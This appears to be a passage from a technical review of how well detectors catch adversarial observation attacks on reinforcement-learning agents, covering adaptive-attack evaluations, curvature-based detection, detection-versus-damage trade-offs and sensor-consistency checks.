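Defenders often test their own methods with attacks that are too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though their developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Lin and colleagues tested their frame predictor only against attackers who did not know about it, not against adaptive ones.

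Xiong and colleagues tested their recurrent autoencoder and denoiser against adaptive attacks. They aimed three of their four attacks at the denoiser and policy together, and added a second goal of fooling the detector. For the fourth, they trained the attacker with the whole defence in place. The defended robots' reward changed by between −28% and +63% compared with their reward under the original attacks. It fell in 16 of the 40 combinations of robot, policy and attack, rose in 23 and stayed the same in one.

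They give two reasons for the increases. The detector and denoiser both sample their codes at random, which makes it harder to find a good perturbation. The attacker also has to fool the policy and the detector at once, and these goals can conflict.

Both difficulties are real, but neither explains why an attacker who knows about the defence would do less harm. Such an attacker can always reuse the original attack, so the best adaptive attack does at least as much damage. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a checklist for people who test defences, tells them to verify that adaptive attacks outperform all others. An increase of a few percent could be random variation between runs, but some increases were much larger. The table shows average rewards with the defence on; the last column is approximate because it was calculated from rounded percentages.

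| Robot and policy | Attack | No attack | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | Largest change of action | 3,506 | 2,219 | 3,620 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | Lowest estimated future reward | 4,712 | 4,329 | 4,760 |
| Ant, PPO | Lowest estimated future reward | 5,538 | 1,042 | 1,460 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | Largest change of action | 7,634 | 6,115 | 4,710 |
| Ant, TD3 | Largest change of action | 5,804 | 3,516 | 2,530 |

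The adaptive attack did no measurable harm in the top two rows, and neither did the other three adaptive attacks on Walker2d's TD3 policy. This strongly suggests that the search for perturbations often failed.

One possible cause is that the attack's formulas add the two goals together with no adjustable weight, so one can easily outweigh the other. Another possible cause is the detector goal, which is described differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, the attacker should reduce the alarm score, which is the distance between the received observation and its reconstruction. The formulas in the appendix instead increase the distance between the reconstruction and the true observation.

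The appendix formula rewards reconstructions far from the true reading, but an attacker avoids an alarm by keeping the reconstruction close to the reported reading. If the true reading is 0 and the attacker reports 0.1, a reconstruction of 0.1 gives an alarm score of zero, which is ideal for the attacker. A reconstruction of −0.3 scores better under the appendix formula because it is further from the truth, but it raises the alarm score to 0.4. If the experiments used this formula, the search may have pushed some perturbations towards an alarm.

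For defenses that use randomness, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends averaging over many random draws when computing an attack, and confirming that the attack works once the randomness is fixed. Xiong and colleagues report neither check. They also give no false negative rates for the adaptive attacks, so we don't know how often these attacks fooled the detector. The 28% drop is the largest their attacks caused, and a better-tuned attack might cause a larger one.

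### Detecting curvature instead of reconstruction error

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested their detector, which scores how the policy's loss curves around an observation, more convincingly. They use curvature because an attacker usually finds a perturbation by searching near the true observation for a point that makes some wrong action likely. They prove that if this search reaches a local minimum of the attacker's loss, the loss can't curve strongly downwards in any direction there, since a small step that way would reduce it further. Clean observations don't come from such a search, and in the experiments the loss around them typically did curve strongly downwards. Real attacks don't always reach a local minimum, so the proof doesn't cover all of them.

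The detector is calibrated with the mean and standard deviation of its score over a clean run. It then flags any observation whose score is too many standard deviations from that mean. Each check needs one gradient and two evaluations of the policy, and the detector doesn't require training a model of clean observations.

They then attacked it with two methods. The first had already defeated an older detector for image classifiers. In six Atari games, it cut the older detector's detection rate to 1.6% or less, hardly above the FPR of 1%, but the curvature detector still caught 86% to 99% of the attacks. The second was a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that is also designed to lower the curvature score. The table compares it with the ordinary version, again at an FPR of 1%.

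| Game | Caught, ordinary attack | Caught, attack aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 98.8% | 84.9% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 44.5% |
| RiverRaid | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Pong | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 38.1% |
| Robotank | 71.3% | 65.7% |

On average, the share of missed attacks rose from 14.5% to 37%. Detection fell in every game, as expected when an adaptive attack works, so this test is better evidence than one in which the attacker often does worse. Even detecting 38% of attacked steps could be useful against a continuous attack. If alarms were independent across steps, the detector would catch 99% of such attacks within ten steps, but would also raise a false alarm in about 10% of clean ten-step stretches.

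Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only settings that reduced the attack's impact by at most 10%, so these rates apply to attacks that stay nearly as damaging as before. They also found that perturbations became less effective as they became harder to detect. An attacker who accepts half the impact might therefore evade detection much more often.

The results show that a useful detector does not have to rely on reconstruction error, but curvature has the same limitation in principle. The false reading of 30 metres could be part of a genuine observation that the attacker recorded on another drive. The attacker would not have found that observation by searching near the true one, so the loss around it should curve as it does around any clean observation. Using both scores would force an attacker to evade both at once. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen did not test that combination or compare their detector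 with PCA or an autoencoder.

### What it costs to avoid an alarm

A detector can be worth having even if an attacker can evade it. Engineers who study industrial control systems often judge detectors this way. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) points out that a detector limits what attackers can do while undetected. The threshold determines how strict that limit is. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) describes a trade-off, identified by Urbina and colleagues, between the number of false alarms and the most damage an undetected attack can do.

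Suppose the true observation in our car example has no residual. If the PCA detector's threshold is set for a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker can push the two speeds apart with a perturbation of length at most 0.258 without raising an alarm. Accepting a false positive rate of 10% lowers this limit to 0.164. Neither threshold limits how far the attacker can falsify the distance, because that change lies inside the clean subspace.

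Franzmeyer and colleagues measured how much avoiding detection weakens an attack. They gave agents in four simulated control tasks a detector that learns how the environment normally changes from step to step, with a false positive rate of 3%. The detector caught earlier attacks almost every time. It rarely caught attacks designed to resemble clean histories, but when detection had no consequences, these attacks reduced the agents' reward by less than the earlier ones did. They did better than the earlier attacks only when the experimenters gave an attacker no credit for episodes in which the detector raised an alarm.

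Chebolu and colleagues found a similar trade-off on the hydraulic rig. The attack that ignored the detector caused the most harmful errors but set off an alarm in at least 94.8% of cases. An attack that weighed harm against detection set off an alarm about half the time and caused harmful errors in 12% to 17% of cases.

A perturbation below the threshold is not necessarily harmless, though, as the false distance in the car shows.

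### Checks on history, actions and other sensors

An attacker who has to produce a believable sequence of observations faces more constraints than one who needs only a single believable observation. In a sequence, a jump in the reported distance from 5 to 30 metres in a tenth of a second would stand out. Lin and colleagues argue that their frame predictor constrains attackers in this way because they can't alter frames that the agent has already stored. To fool the predictor, an attacker would have to start several steps early, which gives the detector more chances to catch the attack. Lin and colleagues did not test this argument. Franzmeyer and colleagues' detector used history and still missed most of the attacks designed to look normal, which counts against relying on history alone.

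Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, prove when a check on states, actions and rewards is guaranteed to work. Their attacker first eavesdrops to learn how the system behaves, then replaces the agent's feedback with simulated states. The agent has learned Q̂(s, a), an estimate of the total discounted reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. V̂(s′) is the highest such estimate in the next state. For each transition, the detector computes

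Q̂(s, a) − r − γV̂(s′)

where *r* is the reward and γ the discount factor. It averages the result over many visits to the same state and action. With perfect estimates and no attack, the average approaches zero. If the estimates are wrong by at most ε, it stays within (1 + γ)ε of zero, so the detector raises an alarm beyond that.

Let Φ be the smallest amount, over all states and actions, by which the errors in the attacker's simulation change the expected value of a transition. The detector is guaranteed to catch the attack without false alarms, given enough data, exactly when

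Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5, Φ has to exceed 1.99, so the agent needs to know its environment well compared with the attacker. If the attacker's simulation is perfect, Φ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds, which is consistent with the general limit. The guarantee also fails if the simulation is right about just one state and action, although the detector may still catch the attack through other states and actions. These results are proofs for systems with a finite number of states, not measured detection rates.

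The agent's own actions can provide another check. Rani and Franceschetti describe, but do not measure, an existing countermeasure called watermarking, in which the controller adds a secret signal to its commands. For example, a car could make tiny random steering movements and check that its sensors register them. An attacker who replays an old recording would fail this check because the recording contains the wrong movements.

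A second sensor helps if the attacker can't falsify it too. Chebolu and colleagues tested how independent checks affect a detector for crop data from five sources. An attacker could control any of 31 combinations of these sources, and six of these combinations allowed undetectable harmful changes. A direct check on fertilizer use reduced the six to two, and another on the area planted left none. This result is for a linear model, not for reinforcement learning.

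Sun and colleagues note that some false histories drift so far from reality that one true observation would expose them, if it arrives before the attack succeeds. For the car, that could be a single reading from a radar the attacker can't access, showing the vehicle in front 5 metres away while there is still time to brake.
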